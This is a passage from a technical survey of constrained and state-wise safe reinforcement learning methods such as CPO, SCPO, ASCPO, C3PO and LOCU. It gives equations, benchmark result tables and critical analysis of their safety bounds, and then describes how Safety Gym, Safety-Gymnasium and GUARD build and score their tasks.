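with the smallest $\mu$ that gives the required reduction. In the two-weight example, $\Delta_r$ raises the cost by 8 and $\Delta_c$ lowers it by 10. With $\beta=0.75$ the cost must fall by 7.5, so $\mu=15.5/18=0.86$. The blended step loses 2.75 units of reward, compared with 4 for pure recovery. Solving the problem exactly would lose only about 1, but Wagner and colleagues consider the exact solution numerically fragile for large networks.

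With a finite number of states and exact updates, the cost provably converges to the lowest achievable value for any $\beta$ above zero. If $\beta$ is also below 1, the reward converges to the best that any policy with that cost can earn. With $\beta=1$, the method is equivalent to CPO, including its recovery step. The only guarantees for the blended step are that a small enough step lowers the cost, and that it does not lower the reward if the recovery step alone would not.

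This table compares the methods on Safety Gymnasium after 20 million steps, with the cost limit set to zero for CPO and PCPO. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 7.5 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 12 / 4.4 |
| Point robot, push | 0.43 / 8.0 | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.4 / 14 |
| Car, push | 0.53 / 14 | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.58 / 17 |
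| Point robot, goals | 2.4 / 18 | −1.5 / 9.3 | −1.6 / 18 |
| Car, goals | 2.1 / 18 | −0.89 / 13 | −0.95 / 17 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860 / 0.0003 | 880 / 0 | 750 / 3.9 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 49 / 0.87 | −3.8 / 0.02 | −8.2 / 73 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of the three with a positive reward on the four push and goal tasks, but CPO was safer. Between 66% and 79% of SB-TRPO's episodes on these tasks had no violations, compared with 77% to 93% of CPO's. SB-TRPO's violations were also severe. Its average cost on the car's goal task was 18, and only 34% of episodes had any violation, so those episodes must have had an average cost of about 53. Although SB-TRPO aims to constrain single steps, it doesn't yet succeed on the harder tasks.

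Raising $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.9 traded reward for safety almost linearly, so $\beta$ is easier to choose than a positive cost budget. When Wagner and colleagues gave the competing methods a budget of 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward.

### C3PO: approaching the limit gradually

CPO can reach the cost limit in a single update. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that reaching the limit early can trap the policy in a safe but mediocre solution. They prefer to keep the policy near the central path, the sequence of optimal policies obtained as a barrier penalty gradually weakens.

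Their method, C3PO, simplifies C-TRPO, an earlier trust-region method from the same group. C-TRPO adds a logarithmic barrier to the KL divergence, so that the trust region itself contains only policies within the budget. C3PO replaces the barrier with a simple penalty. If $b=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ is the remaining budget, and $\mathbb{A}_r$ and $\mathbb{A}_c$ are the surrogate changes in reward and cost, C3PO maximises

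$$\mathbb{A}_r(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big\{0,\ \mathbb{A}_c(\pi)-\min\{b,\ w\,b\}\big\}$$

With $w=0.05$, the value Milosevic and colleagues used, an update may use 5% of the remaining budget without a penalty. If the limit is 25, the cost may rise by 1 when it is 5 and by 0.5 when it is 15, so the policy approaches the limit in ever smaller steps. If the cost is 30, $b$ is $-5$ and the penalty applies unless the update lowers the cost by 5, so C3PO needs no recovery phase.

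If the problem is convex, a large enough penalty coefficient $\kappa$ provably gives the same solution as a hard constraint on each update. C3PO solves the penalized problem with PPO's clipped objective, which only roughly limits the change in the policy, so CPO's bound doesn't carry over. C3PO constrains the cumulative cost, not the cost of each step.

Milosevic and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with a limit of 25. The entries again give reward and cost.

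| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,019 / 13.2 | 3,106 / 25.1 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,458 / 13.3 | 2,841 / 12.1 | 2,824 / 23.1 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,746 / 12.2 | 5,569 / 16.2 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,674 / 9.9 | 1,621 / 17.7 | 1,696 / 25.7 |
| Car, buttons | 2.3 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 1.1 / 33.5 |
| Point robot, goals | 23.8 / 37.9 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 20.4 / 28.2 |
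| Racecar, circle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 29.8 / 23.1 |
| Point robot, push | 4.5 / 20.2 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 28.9 |

CPO ended above the cost limit on five of the eight tasks, though only slightly on two of them. C3PO and C-TRPO each exceeded it on two. C3PO earned less reward than CPO on all four locomotion tasks, where its cost stayed well below the limit, although Milosevic and colleagues say that following the central path does not reduce the final reward. It earned more than CPO on three of the navigation tasks, but ended well over the limit on two of those.

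### LOCU: several limits at once

A walking robot may have separate limits on tilt, height, speed and energy. PCPO can handle these by projecting the step onto one limit after another, but the result depends on the order. Suppose the reward step is again $(0.8,0.6)$, one limit requires $x\le0.5$ and another requires $0.6x+0.8y\le0.5$. Projecting onto the limit on $x$ first gives a reward gain of 2.46, compared with 2.70 in the other order. The best step that satisfies both limits, $(0.5,0.25)$, gains 2.75.

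CPO treats the limits jointly, but the calculation becomes unstable when several cost gradients point in nearly the same direction. LOCU, the method by Lim and Yoo, prepares the problem before solving it:

1. It discards every limit that no step inside the trust region could reach.
2. It groups limits with nearly parallel gradients and picks one gradient from each group. It still enforces all the limits in the group.
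3. It converts these gradients and the reward gradient into perpendicular directions of equal length, using a symmetric method that Per-Olov Löwdin developed for quantum chemistry. The order of the limits does not affect the result.
4. It finds the best step in these few directions, where the trust region is an ordinary ball.

When the policy breaks some limits, LOCU looks for a step that lowers every cost that exceeds its limit and keeps the others within theirs. These properties hold for the linear approximation, and Lim and Yoo do not guarantee that training as a whole converges.

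Tests of LOCU used simulations of Cassie, a two-legged robot, and the four-legged Laikago, with limits on tilt, height and the timing of footsteps. LOCU and SDAC, another trust-region method for several constraints, satisfied all three limits and earned the most reward. Their results differed when Cassie also had to reach goals under limits on speed, energy and contact with hazards. Early violations of the tilt and height limits were about 30 times the allowed amount, and much of SDAC's updates went toward the wrong constraints. A better solver only partly fixed this. The same solver did much better with LOCU's perpendicular directions, which suggests that making the directions perpendicular matters more than the choice of solver.

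Lim and Yoo then added two looser copies of each limit, for a total of 18. LOCU satisfied all of them without losing reward. By the end of training, an average update involved only 4.9 limits and 2.8 directions. In a parallel implementation of a simpler task, going from 6 to 15 limits lengthened training only from 10 minutes 19 seconds to 10 minutes 44 seconds.

LOCU constrains total cost, and in the walking tasks each limit applies to the expected total plus about 1.3 or 2.1 standard deviations, depending on the setting. This discourages policies whose total cost varies widely, but the Cassie robot can still tilt past its 15-degree threshold on some steps without exceeding the limit.

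## Trust-region updates that bound the worst cost of an episode

If the highest cost of any step in an episode is within the limit, so is the cost of every step. State-wise constrained policy optimization (SCPO) therefore uses CPO's update but limits the highest cost instead of the total, so one constraint covers the whole episode. Zhao and colleagues estimate that if each step had its own constraint, the computing time would grow almost with the cube of the episode's length.

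CPO's theory applies only to costs summed over an episode, so it does not directly cover the maximum cost. SCPO's main idea is to write that maximum as a sum.

### Turning a maximum into a sum

The agent keeps a record $M$ of the highest cost so far, which starts at zero. At each step, the increment $D$ is the amount by which the new cost exceeds the record:

$$D_t=\max\{C_t-M_t,\ 0\},\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t$$

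Suppose a robot's costs over five steps are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3:

| Step | Cost | Record before the step | Increment | Increments from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The increments add up to 0.5, the highest cost. The record has to be part of the state, because a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3 to a clean episode but nothing to one that has already reached 0.5. With this larger state and the increments as its costs, the problem becomes a maximum Markov decision process (MMDP). SCPO requires the expected sum of increments to stay within the step limit:

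$$J_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}D_t\Big]\ \le\ w$$

The sum has no discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, an increment at step 500 would count for less than 1% of its size, and the sum would no longer equal the maximum.

The reachability method of Yu and colleagues also constrains the worst violation, but it computes the maximum directly. Zhao and colleagues argue in their later paper on ASCPO that the sum is more useful because existing proofs about sums apply to it, whereas no learned reachability method had comparable error bounds.

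### The SCPO update

SCPO's central theorem limits how much the expected highest cost can rise when a new policy $\pi'$ replaces the old policy $\pi$:

$$J_D(\pi')-J_D(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_D^{\pi}(s,a)+2(H+1)\,\epsilon\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\Big]$$

The advantage $A_D^\pi$ is positive if an action is expected to raise the episode's highest cost by more than the old policy's usual behaviour would. The weights $\bar d_\pi$ count the old policy's visits to each state, so the expectation is a sum over the $H+1$ steps of an episode. As in CPO's bound, $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies and $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state, except that the advantage here is that of the increments, $A_D^\pi$.

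The proof follows CPO's but replaces the infinite discounted sum with a finite sum over the episode, and ends by taking the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Each update then maximises the reward surrogate inside the trust region, subject to

$$J_D(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar d_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_D^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]+2(H+1)\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\delta/2}\ \le\ w$$

The last term on the left is the slack, an allowance for the new policy visiting different states. CPO leaves it out and only bounds how far the cost can exceed the limit. SCPO's formula includes it, so in theory every new policy satisfies $J_D\le w$. Otherwise SCPO works like CPO, with linear approximations, a recovery step and a line search.

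### Testing the bound

In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues used episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a trust region of $\delta=0.02$, which makes the slack $2\times1001\times0.1\,\epsilon$, or about $200\,\epsilon$. Suppose the cost is 1 when the robot touches a pillar and 0 otherwise. The highest cost cannot exceed 1, so the bound no longer rules out any cost once $\epsilon$ is above 0.005. This happens if, in even one state, the new policy's choice of action changes the chance of a collision by more than half a percentage point.

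The slack should probably be larger still, because the step that introduces $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ holds for averages, while $\bar d_\pi$ is a sum over the whole episode. Correcting for this multiplies the slack by $\sqrt{H+1}$, which gives about $6{,}300\,\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues make a similar error in the bound on how much reward an update can lose. They print $1-\gamma$ in the denominator, but their derivation gives $(1-\gamma)^2$, as in CPO. With their settings, the correction raises the bound from $20\,\epsilon$ to $1{,}980\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now refers to the reward advantage.

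Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that the cost bound is tight. They trained a point-shaped robot among eight hazards and compared the predicted upper bound at each update with the true expected highest cost. After an initial period, the prediction stayed about 0.001 above the true value, which was between 0.01 and 0.05. But a gap of 0.001 can include a slack of $200\,\epsilon$ only if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.000005. More likely, the plotted prediction included little or none of the slack. In that case, the surrogate may be accurate, but its accuracy does not make the guarantee tight.

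The limit in all these experiments was zero, which changes the role of the slack. The algorithm computes

$$c=J_D(\pi_k)+2(H+1)\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\delta/2}-w$$

and the line search accepts a new policy if its surrogate cost rises by no more than $\max(-c,0)$. With $w=0$, $c$ is never negative, so the line search only checks that the surrogate cost does not rise. The size of the slack has no effect on this check. The promise that $J_D\le w$ has little force here either, because only a policy that never breaks the rule could satisfy it.

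With a large slack, no step inside the trust region would appear to reach a cost of zero, so SCPO would keep taking recovery steps that ignore the reward. Its rewards were close to those of unconstrained TRPO, so the implementation probably uses little slack, but Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they calculate $\epsilon$. In practice, SCPO is best understood as a method that tries to lower the expected highest cost at every update, without a useful bound on the result.

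### Learning from targets that are mostly zero

To estimate the advantage, SCPO trains a network to predict the sum of the increments still to come (last column of the table above). During an episode, these targets fall in steps and are zero after the highest cost. If that cost comes at step 200 of 1,000, about 800 of the targets are zero, and in an episode without violations they all are. A network that always predicted zero would therefore have a small average error but be useless.

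SCPO therefore discards zero targets until there are as many zero targets as non-zero ones. In a test with a drone and eight floating hazards, this sub-sampling raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero. Duplicating the non-zero targets instead did not work well.

Sub-sampling also makes the network overestimate cost increments. If 5% of visits to some kind of state lead to an increment of 0.2 and the rest lead to none, the correct prediction is 0.01, but on balanced data the network learns to predict 0.1. Conservative safety critics are deliberately trained to overestimate risk, and SCPO may benefit from the same effect unintentionally.

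### From a point robot to a humanoid

Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on seven simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. The cost was the robot's depth inside a hazard, or 1 for each step in contact with a pillar. Every safe method had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the final cost per episode, then the cost rate over training, for the tasks with eight obstacles. FAC is the method that uses a multiplier for each state.

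| Robot and obstacles | TRPO | CPO | FAC | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, hazards | 0.54 / 0.0071 | 0.29 / 0.0041 | 0.48 / 0.0059 | 0.14 / 0.0020 |
| Point, pillars | 3.48 / 0.0212 | 0.57 / 0.0166 | 0.43 / 0.0068 | 0.26 / 0.0024 |
| Swimmer, hazards | 0.48 / 0.0067 | 0.42 / 0.0045 | 0.56 / 0.0056 | 0.15 / 0.0030 |
| Drone, hazards | 0.46 / 0.0057 | 0.69 / 0.0041 | 0.11 / 0.0022 | 0.05 / 0.0012 |
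| Ant (four legs), hazards | 0.19 / 0.0084 | 0.13 / 0.0066 | 0.10 / 0.0051 | 0.03 / 0.0021 |
| Walker (two legs), hazards | 0.33 / 0.0096 | 0.18 / 0.0069 | 0.13 / 0.0049 | 0.05 / 0.0029 |

SCPO had the lowest cost rate on all 14 tasks with detailed results. It also had the lowest episode cost on all but the two easier drone tasks, where the safety layer did better. Its reward was within 3% of TRPO's except on the task with eight pillars, where it was 7% lower. SCPO therefore improved safety substantially with little loss of reward, but each number averages only two training runs. It did not eliminate violations. On the task with eight pillars, the final policy touched a pillar on an average of 0.26 steps per episode.

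On the humanoid, which has 17 controls, SCPO had the lowest cost rate but a higher cost per episode than several other methods. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its more cautious routes around hazards, which made episodes longer. For example, a cost of 0.001 per step over 500 steps adds up to 0.5, while 0.002 per step over 200 steps adds up to 0.4. SCPO doesn't directly limit either the cost rate or the total cost per episode. They plotted the highest cost per episode only for SCPO, on the ant and the walker, so the comparison does not show how well the other methods limit it.

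SCPO took about as long to train as CPO and used slightly more processor capacity. Zhao and colleagues also scaled up the penalty in a Lagrangian version of TRPO, which lowered the cost considerably but made the reward rise much more slowly.

### Why SCPO does better when the limit is zero

When costs are never negative and both limits are zero, constraints on the total cost and on the highest cost allow the same policies. CPO and SCPO were therefore searching for a policy in the same set, so SCPO's advantage must come from how it searches, although Zhao and colleagues attribute it to limiting the highest cost directly.

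The most plausible reason is that the two methods learn from different signals. Suppose one robot enters a hazard for 5 steps at a depth of 0.1, and another gets stuck there for 400 steps at the same depth. Their total costs are 0.5 and 40, so the second episode has far more influence on CPO's update, and CPO learns mainly how to get unstuck. The highest cost is 0.1 in both episodes, so SCPO weights them equally and learns to avoid entering the hazard. SCPO's estimates should also be less noisy, because one long accident cannot outweigh the other episodes. With pillars, the expected highest cost is the probability that an episode contains a collision.

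The added state variable is a weaker explanation. The record stays at zero until the first violation, so it cannot help the policy avoid one. After that, any cost up to the record adds no increment, so including the record in the state would, if anything, encourage riskier behavior. The variable mainly helps the network predict the increments.

The finite horizon could matter more, but its effect is probably small on these tasks because a robot usually enters a hazard soon after the action that sends it there. The effect would be larger with longer delays, since CPO discounts future costs and SCPO does not. With $\gamma=0.99$, CPO counts a collision 100 steps ahead at 37% of its full cost. Sub-sampling also contributes, as the drone test showed, and CPO has no equivalent.

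These explanations are untested, because Zhao and colleagues did not run CPO without discounting or with the record in its state. The advantage is also less reliable than the table suggests. In the group's later comparison, SCPO had a higher episode cost than unconstrained TRPO on three tasks.

### ASCPO: limiting the variance as well

A robot that exceeds its speed limit by 8 km/h in a tenth of its episodes has an expected highest cost of 0.8, so it satisfies SCPO's constraint for $w=1$. Absolute state-wise constrained policy optimization (ASCPO) also counts the variance of the highest cost:

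$$\mathbb{E}[X]+k\,\mathrm{Var}[X]\ \le\ w,\qquad X=\max_t C_t$$

The robot's variance is 5.76. With $k=7$, the value that Zhao and colleagues used, the left side is 41, far above the limit.

The constraint provides a probability guarantee through Cantelli's inequality. For any random variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any $t>0$,

$$\Pr[X\ge\mu+t]\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}$$

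Setting $t=k\sigma^2$ and dividing the top and bottom by $\sigma^2$ gives

$$\Pr[X\le\mu+k\sigma^2]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{k^2\sigma^2+1}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{k^2\psi+1}$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance of any policy the algorithm could choose. If $\mu+k\sigma^2$ is within the limit, the highest cost is within it with at least this probability. The guarantee weakens quickly as $\psi$ shrinks:

| Smallest variance $\psi$ | Guaranteed confidence with $k=7$ | $k$ needed for 95% |
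|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 13.8 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 43.6 |
| 0.001 | 4.7% | 137.8 |

Variances are typically small in the hazard tasks. If a robot can go at most 0.2 deep into a hazard and the expected highest cost is 0.03, the variance cannot exceed 0.0051, so the guaranteed confidence is at most 20%. Zhao and colleagues assume that $\psi$ is positive, but a policy that keeps the robot still in a safe place has zero variance, which makes the confidence guaranteed for every policy zero as well.

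Adding $k$ standard deviations instead would avoid this problem. Cantelli's inequality then gives a confidence of $1-1/(k^2+1)$, which is 98% for $k=7$ whatever the variance. The constraint would also no longer depend on the choice of units. If an engineer switches from metres to centimetres, the mean grows by a factor of 100 but the variance by 10,000, so ASCPO's constraint becomes much stricter.

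#### Predicting the variance of a new policy

ASCPO needs an upper bound on the variance of an episode's highest cost under the new policy before the agent tries that policy. It splits this variance into the average variance among episodes with the same starting state and the variance between the averages of different starting states. Suppose half of all episodes start in the open and always have a highest cost of 0. The other half start near a hazard and have a highest cost of 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. The average variance within a starting state is then 0.02 and the variance between the averages is 0.01, for a total of 0.03.

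Zhao and colleagues derive a bound on each part, but the bounds are very loose. The first includes twice the largest one-step variance, summed over every step of the episode, even if the new policy is identical to the old one. With 1,000 steps and a largest one-step variance of 0.0001, this term adds 0.2 to the variance and 1.4 to the constraint. The second bound has a term that should grow with $H(H-1)$, but they print it as $H(1-H)$, which would lower the bound instead of raising it.

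The algorithm they trained replaces two of the quantities in these bounds with hand-tuned constants, and it averages over states where the theory requires a maximum. They report that these changes made training more stable, but the probability theorem no longer applies to the result.

The limit was again zero in the experiments. A non-negative highest cost can satisfy $\mathbb{E}[X]+k\,\mathrm{Var}[X]\le0$ only if it is always zero, so ASCPO, SCPO and CPO were all searching for the same policies. The variance term changes how the agent learns by giving severe accidents more weight. Roughly, an episode counts as $X+7X^2$, so a highest cost of 0.2 counts 21 times as much as one of 0.02, compared with 10 times without the variance term.

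### ASCPO's results

Zhao and colleagues compared ASCPO with 11 other methods on 19 tasks. They again used two training runs, but trained every robot for 6 million steps, whereas the ant and the walker had trained for 30 million in the SCPO experiments. The table gives episode cost and cost rate for tasks with eight obstacles. "Ghosts" are moving hazards.

| Robot and obstacles | TRPO | CPO | SCPO | ASCPO |
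|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, hazards | 0.62 / 0.0073 | 0.20 / 0.0036 | 0.09 / 0.0016 | 0.04 / 0.0013 |
| Point, pillars | 2.36 / 0.0216 | 0.84 / 0.0157 | 3.26 / 0.0129 | 0.43 / 0.0106 |
| Point, ghosts | 0.51 / 0.0069 | 0.17 / 0.0033 | 0.09 / 0.0022 | 0.03 / 0.0013 |
| Swimmer, hazards | 0.78 / 0.0103 | 0.81 / 0.0088 | 1.01 / 0.0089 | 0.76 / 0.0075 |
| Drone, hazards | 0.23 / 0.0018 | 0.10 / 0.0009 | 0.07 / 0.0005 | 0.01 / 0.0003 |
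| Arm with three joints, hazards | 1.07 / 0.0136 | 0.55 / 0.0084 | 0.67 / 0.0100 | 0.27 / 0.0075 |
| Ant, hazards | 0.40 / 0.0094 | 0.33 / 0.0082 | 0.30 / 0.0082 | 0.20 / 0.0070 |
| Walker, hazards | 0.42 / 0.0098 | 0.32 / 0.0082 | 0.28 / 0.0077 | 0.19 / 0.0064 |

The humanoid's published results match the arm's in nearly every entry, presumably because of a copying error, so they are unusable. On the other 18 tasks, ASCPO had the lowest episode cost on 15 and the lowest cost rate on 12, counting ties. Its reward was never more than 4% below TRPO's. It did worst with four or eight pillars, where FAC was safer on both measures. The swimmer among eight hazards was hardly safer with ASCPO than with no constraint.

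SCPO's results were much less consistent. For the point robot with a single hazard, it had the lowest cost rate but only about half the reward of the other methods.

On the harder robots, a Lagrangian method sometimes had a low cost rate. Zhao and colleagues discount this result because the method's robots were slow to learn the task, and long episodes lower the cost rate. The objection is fair, but it also applies to SCPO's humanoid, whose low cost rate they had counted as a success.

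Zhao and colleagues also combine reward, episode cost and cost rate into one score relative to TRPO, and ASCPO scores far higher than the other methods. The score divides TRPO's cost by each method's cost, so it becomes very large when a method's cost is close to zero. On the swimmer task with one hazard, ASCPO's cost rounds to 0.0000 and the ratio is more than 1,800, so this one task can determine the average over all 19.

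How costs vary between episodes is a better test of the method's purpose. On four tasks, ASCPO had the lowest average episode cost and kept the maximum well controlled. For the swimmer with one hazard, Zhao and colleagues ran 50 episodes from each of five starting states, and even the highest episode cost stayed within the limit of zero. This is encouraging, though 250 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of about one episode in 85.

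#### Changes to the algorithm

ASCPO keeps SCPO's sub-sampling and adds a penalty whenever the network's prediction rises from one step to the next, because the targets in an episode never rise. On four tasks, this made the cost fall faster and lowered the cost rate. But a correct prediction can rise during an episode. If one episode in ten ends up 0.2 deep in a hazard and the others stay out, the correct prediction is 0.02 at the start and 0.2 once the robot is heading straight for the hazard. The penalty makes this increase harder for the network to learn, so its benefit probably comes from smoother predictions.

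Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with larger Lagrangian penalties and again found lower costs but slower learning. They also built PASCPO, which replaces the trust region with PPO's clipped objective and handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. On four tasks, PASCPO had lower costs than a tuned Lagrangian version of PPO. It needed less computation than ASCPO but performed somewhat worse. ASCPO used less than 1% more computing resources than CPO or SCPO.

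### Limits on the tail of the total cost

Other researchers keep the total cost but replace the average over episodes with a stricter measure, such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of episodes. If nine episodes in ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 80, the mean is 8, but the CVaR of the worst tenth is 80. A policy with these costs meets a limit of 10 on the mean but not on the CVaR.

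Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Qisong Yang and colleagues published in 2021, limits the CVaR of future cost. Its first version approximates that cost by a normal distribution, for which the CVaR of the worst tenth is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. Because it adds standard deviations, changing the units of cost does not alter the constraint, unlike in ASCPO. But WCSAC limits the total cost, so a single dangerous step can still use up an episode's whole budget.

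CVaR could also apply to an episode's highest cost. If the CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes is within the limit, at least 95% of episodes are within it too, with no need for a minimum variance. But CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends only on the worst episodes. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of CPO with a CVaR constraint. It had a higher episode cost than ordinary CPO on 15 of the 18 usable tasks, although the constraint should make it more cautious. That suggests noisy estimates or poor tuning more than a flaw in CVaR.

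Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the expected excess over the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{G-b,\ 0\}\big]\ \approx\ 0$$

where $G$ is the total cost of an episode and $b$ the budget. An episode that stays under budget cannot compensate for one that goes over. In the example above, with a budget of 10, the expected excess is 7, so the policy fails. If the excess were exactly zero, every episode would be within the budget with probability one.

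Their method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), adds a running account of past rewards and costs to the state, which they call the stock. For the cost, it starts at $-b$ and follows the rule

$$Z_{t+1}=\frac{Z_t+C_t}{\gamma}$$

This is Sauté RL's remaining budget with the sign reversed. Like the record in the MMDP, it gives the policy the part of the past that the constraint depends on. UCP trains a critic to predict the whole distribution of future rewards and costs and uses a Lagrange multiplier that depends on the initial stock. A user can change the budget after training because it is an input to the policy.

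Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared UCP with a version that limits only the mean cost, using a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car drives to goals. That version kept its mean cost slightly below the budget, but many of its episodes exceeded it, some with more than twice the allowed cost. UCP reduced the expected excess to almost zero and lost relatively little reward. They report that UCP matched or outperformed all its competitors on six speed-limit tasks and clearly outperformed them on 16 navigation tasks.

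UCP accounts for variation between episodes, which SCPO does not, but it allows the cost to concentrate in a single step, which SCPO is designed to prevent. With a budget of zero, UCP would enforce a state-wise constraint, because any cost would exceed the budget.

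## How the locomotion benchmarks are built and scored

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a collection of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents respect safety constraints while they train. Most of the results so far come from it or from suites that copied much of its design. Interpreting the published numbers requires knowing what these suites count as a violation and how many violations they allow.

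### One episode in Safety Gym

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe 18 tasks with safety constraints. In one of the easiest, PointGoal1, a small robot drives around a flat floor to reach a series of goals. Circles on the floor mark hazards, which the robot must not enter.

The robot has four motion sensors: an accelerometer, a velocimeter, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. It finds objects with a simulated lidar that covers one kind of object at a time. The simulator looks up where the hazards are and gives the robot their closeness in each direction, so the robot never has to work out which objects are dangerous. Real lidar would miss a circle on the floor, because it measures the distance to whatever its beam hits.

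At every step the policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one to drive forward or backward and one to turn. The robot earns reward for moving closer to the goal and more for reaching it. A new goal then appears elsewhere, while the hazards stay where they are.

The robot receives a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside a hazard and 0 for every other step. The room also contains a vase, but hitting it adds no cost. Hazards have no physical effect, so the robot can drive through one and keep collecting reward. An episode always ends after 1,000 steps. Each episode has a new random layout, so the policy cannot memorise a safe route.

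Ray and colleagues chose a cost limit of 25 per episode for their Safety Gym experiments, and many later papers use the same number, though the benchmark doesn't set a limit. This limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, or 2.5%. The point robot trained for 10 million steps, so a run could include 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the limit on average.

On some tasks, an agent trained without regard to safety has a cost not far above the limit. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a point robot on their version of this task with plain PPO. Its cost was 48 per episode, so a safe method only had to halve that to meet the limit. The gap was much larger on a task where a car had to press buttons, with a PPO cost of 399.

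The other Safety Gym tasks have more obstacles and use robots that are harder to control, such as a car with two separately driven wheels and the four-legged Doggo. The robot may have to press buttons or push a box, and the obstacles include fragile vases, rigid pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Each step in which the robot breaks a rule has a cost of 1, even if it breaks several at once, for example by touching a gremlin while standing in a hazard.

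### Other physics, disturbances and speed limits

Sven Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) runs on a different physics engine. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) credits Bullet-Safety-Gym with realistic robots but notes that it has few robot types and only navigation tasks.

Safe Control Gym, from 2022, has much simpler systems: a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone that moves in one or two dimensions. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, describes the suite's algorithms as ranging from classical control to reinforcement learning. Users can disturb the robot's commands or state and change its mass, which makes the suite well suited to testing barrier functions and other filters that rely on a model.

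Safety-Gymnasium is the most direct successor to Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym because the software connecting it to its physics engine had not been updated since 2021. They added a racing car and a four-legged ant, tasks with camera images, and tasks for several agents at once. They also adjusted the point robot and the car to stop them from shaking, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable, even on tasks with the same name.

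The velocity tasks use six standard simulated robots: an ant, a half-cheetah, a hopper, a humanoid, a swimmer and a walker. The robot earns more reward the faster it moves forward, but each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. Reward and safety therefore conflict constantly, whereas in navigation tasks the robot meets a hazard only occasionally. With plain PPO, the ant had a cost of 944 per episode.

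A speed limit is a natural state-wise constraint, but velocity tasks are probably easier than navigation tasks because there are no obstacles to predict and a robot that is moving too fast can slow down. Ji and colleagues found that safe methods earned similar rewards on the velocity tasks, but that on the navigation tasks, which have random layouts, the results differed more and the costs oscillated strongly.

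### GUARD's robots, tasks and ghosts

GUARD comes from the Carnegie Mellon group behind ISSA and SCPO. Zhao and colleagues write that it supports 11 robots, but they list only eight:

| Robot | Body | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Chain of three links | 2 |
| Ant | Four legs | 8 |
| Walker | Two legs, torso at a fixed height | 10 |
| Humanoid | Two legs, arms fixed in place | 6 or 8 |
| Hopper | One leg | 5 or 6 |
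| Arm3 | Fixed arm with three joints | 3 |
| Arm6 | Fixed arm with six joints | 6 |
| Drone | Four propellers | 4 |

Both totals appear to be correct. GUARD adds eight robots to Safety Gym's Point, Car and Doggo, which makes 11. Its totals of seven tasks (four new and three from Safety Gym) and eight constraint types (three new and five from Safety Gym) also include the inherited ones. The table has two numbers each for the humanoid and the hopper because the paper's descriptions give a lower number than its lists of motors.

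GUARD's four tasks are:

- Goal, in which the robot moves to a series of positions, in three dimensions for the drone and the arms
- Push, in which it pushes a ball to a goal, which is harder than pushing a box because the ball can roll away
- Chase, in which it follows several targets that move away from it
- Defense, in which it keeps moving targets out of a protected circle

Zhao and colleagues distinguish obstacles that a robot can cross from those that it cannot. Crossing a hazard adds cost but doesn't affect the robot's motion, so training on reward alone gives a policy no incentive to go around it. Such training does give an incentive to avoid pillars, because they block the robot's way.

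Ghosts are hazards that move toward the robot, and users can make them solid or crossable. If $x$ is the ghost's position, its velocity is

$$\dot x=\begin{cases}v_0\,(x_{\text{centre}}-x) & \text{if it is more than } r_0 \text{ from the centre of the arena}\\ v_1\,(x_{\text{robot}}-x) & \text{if it is inside the arena and more than } r_1 \text{ from the robot}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

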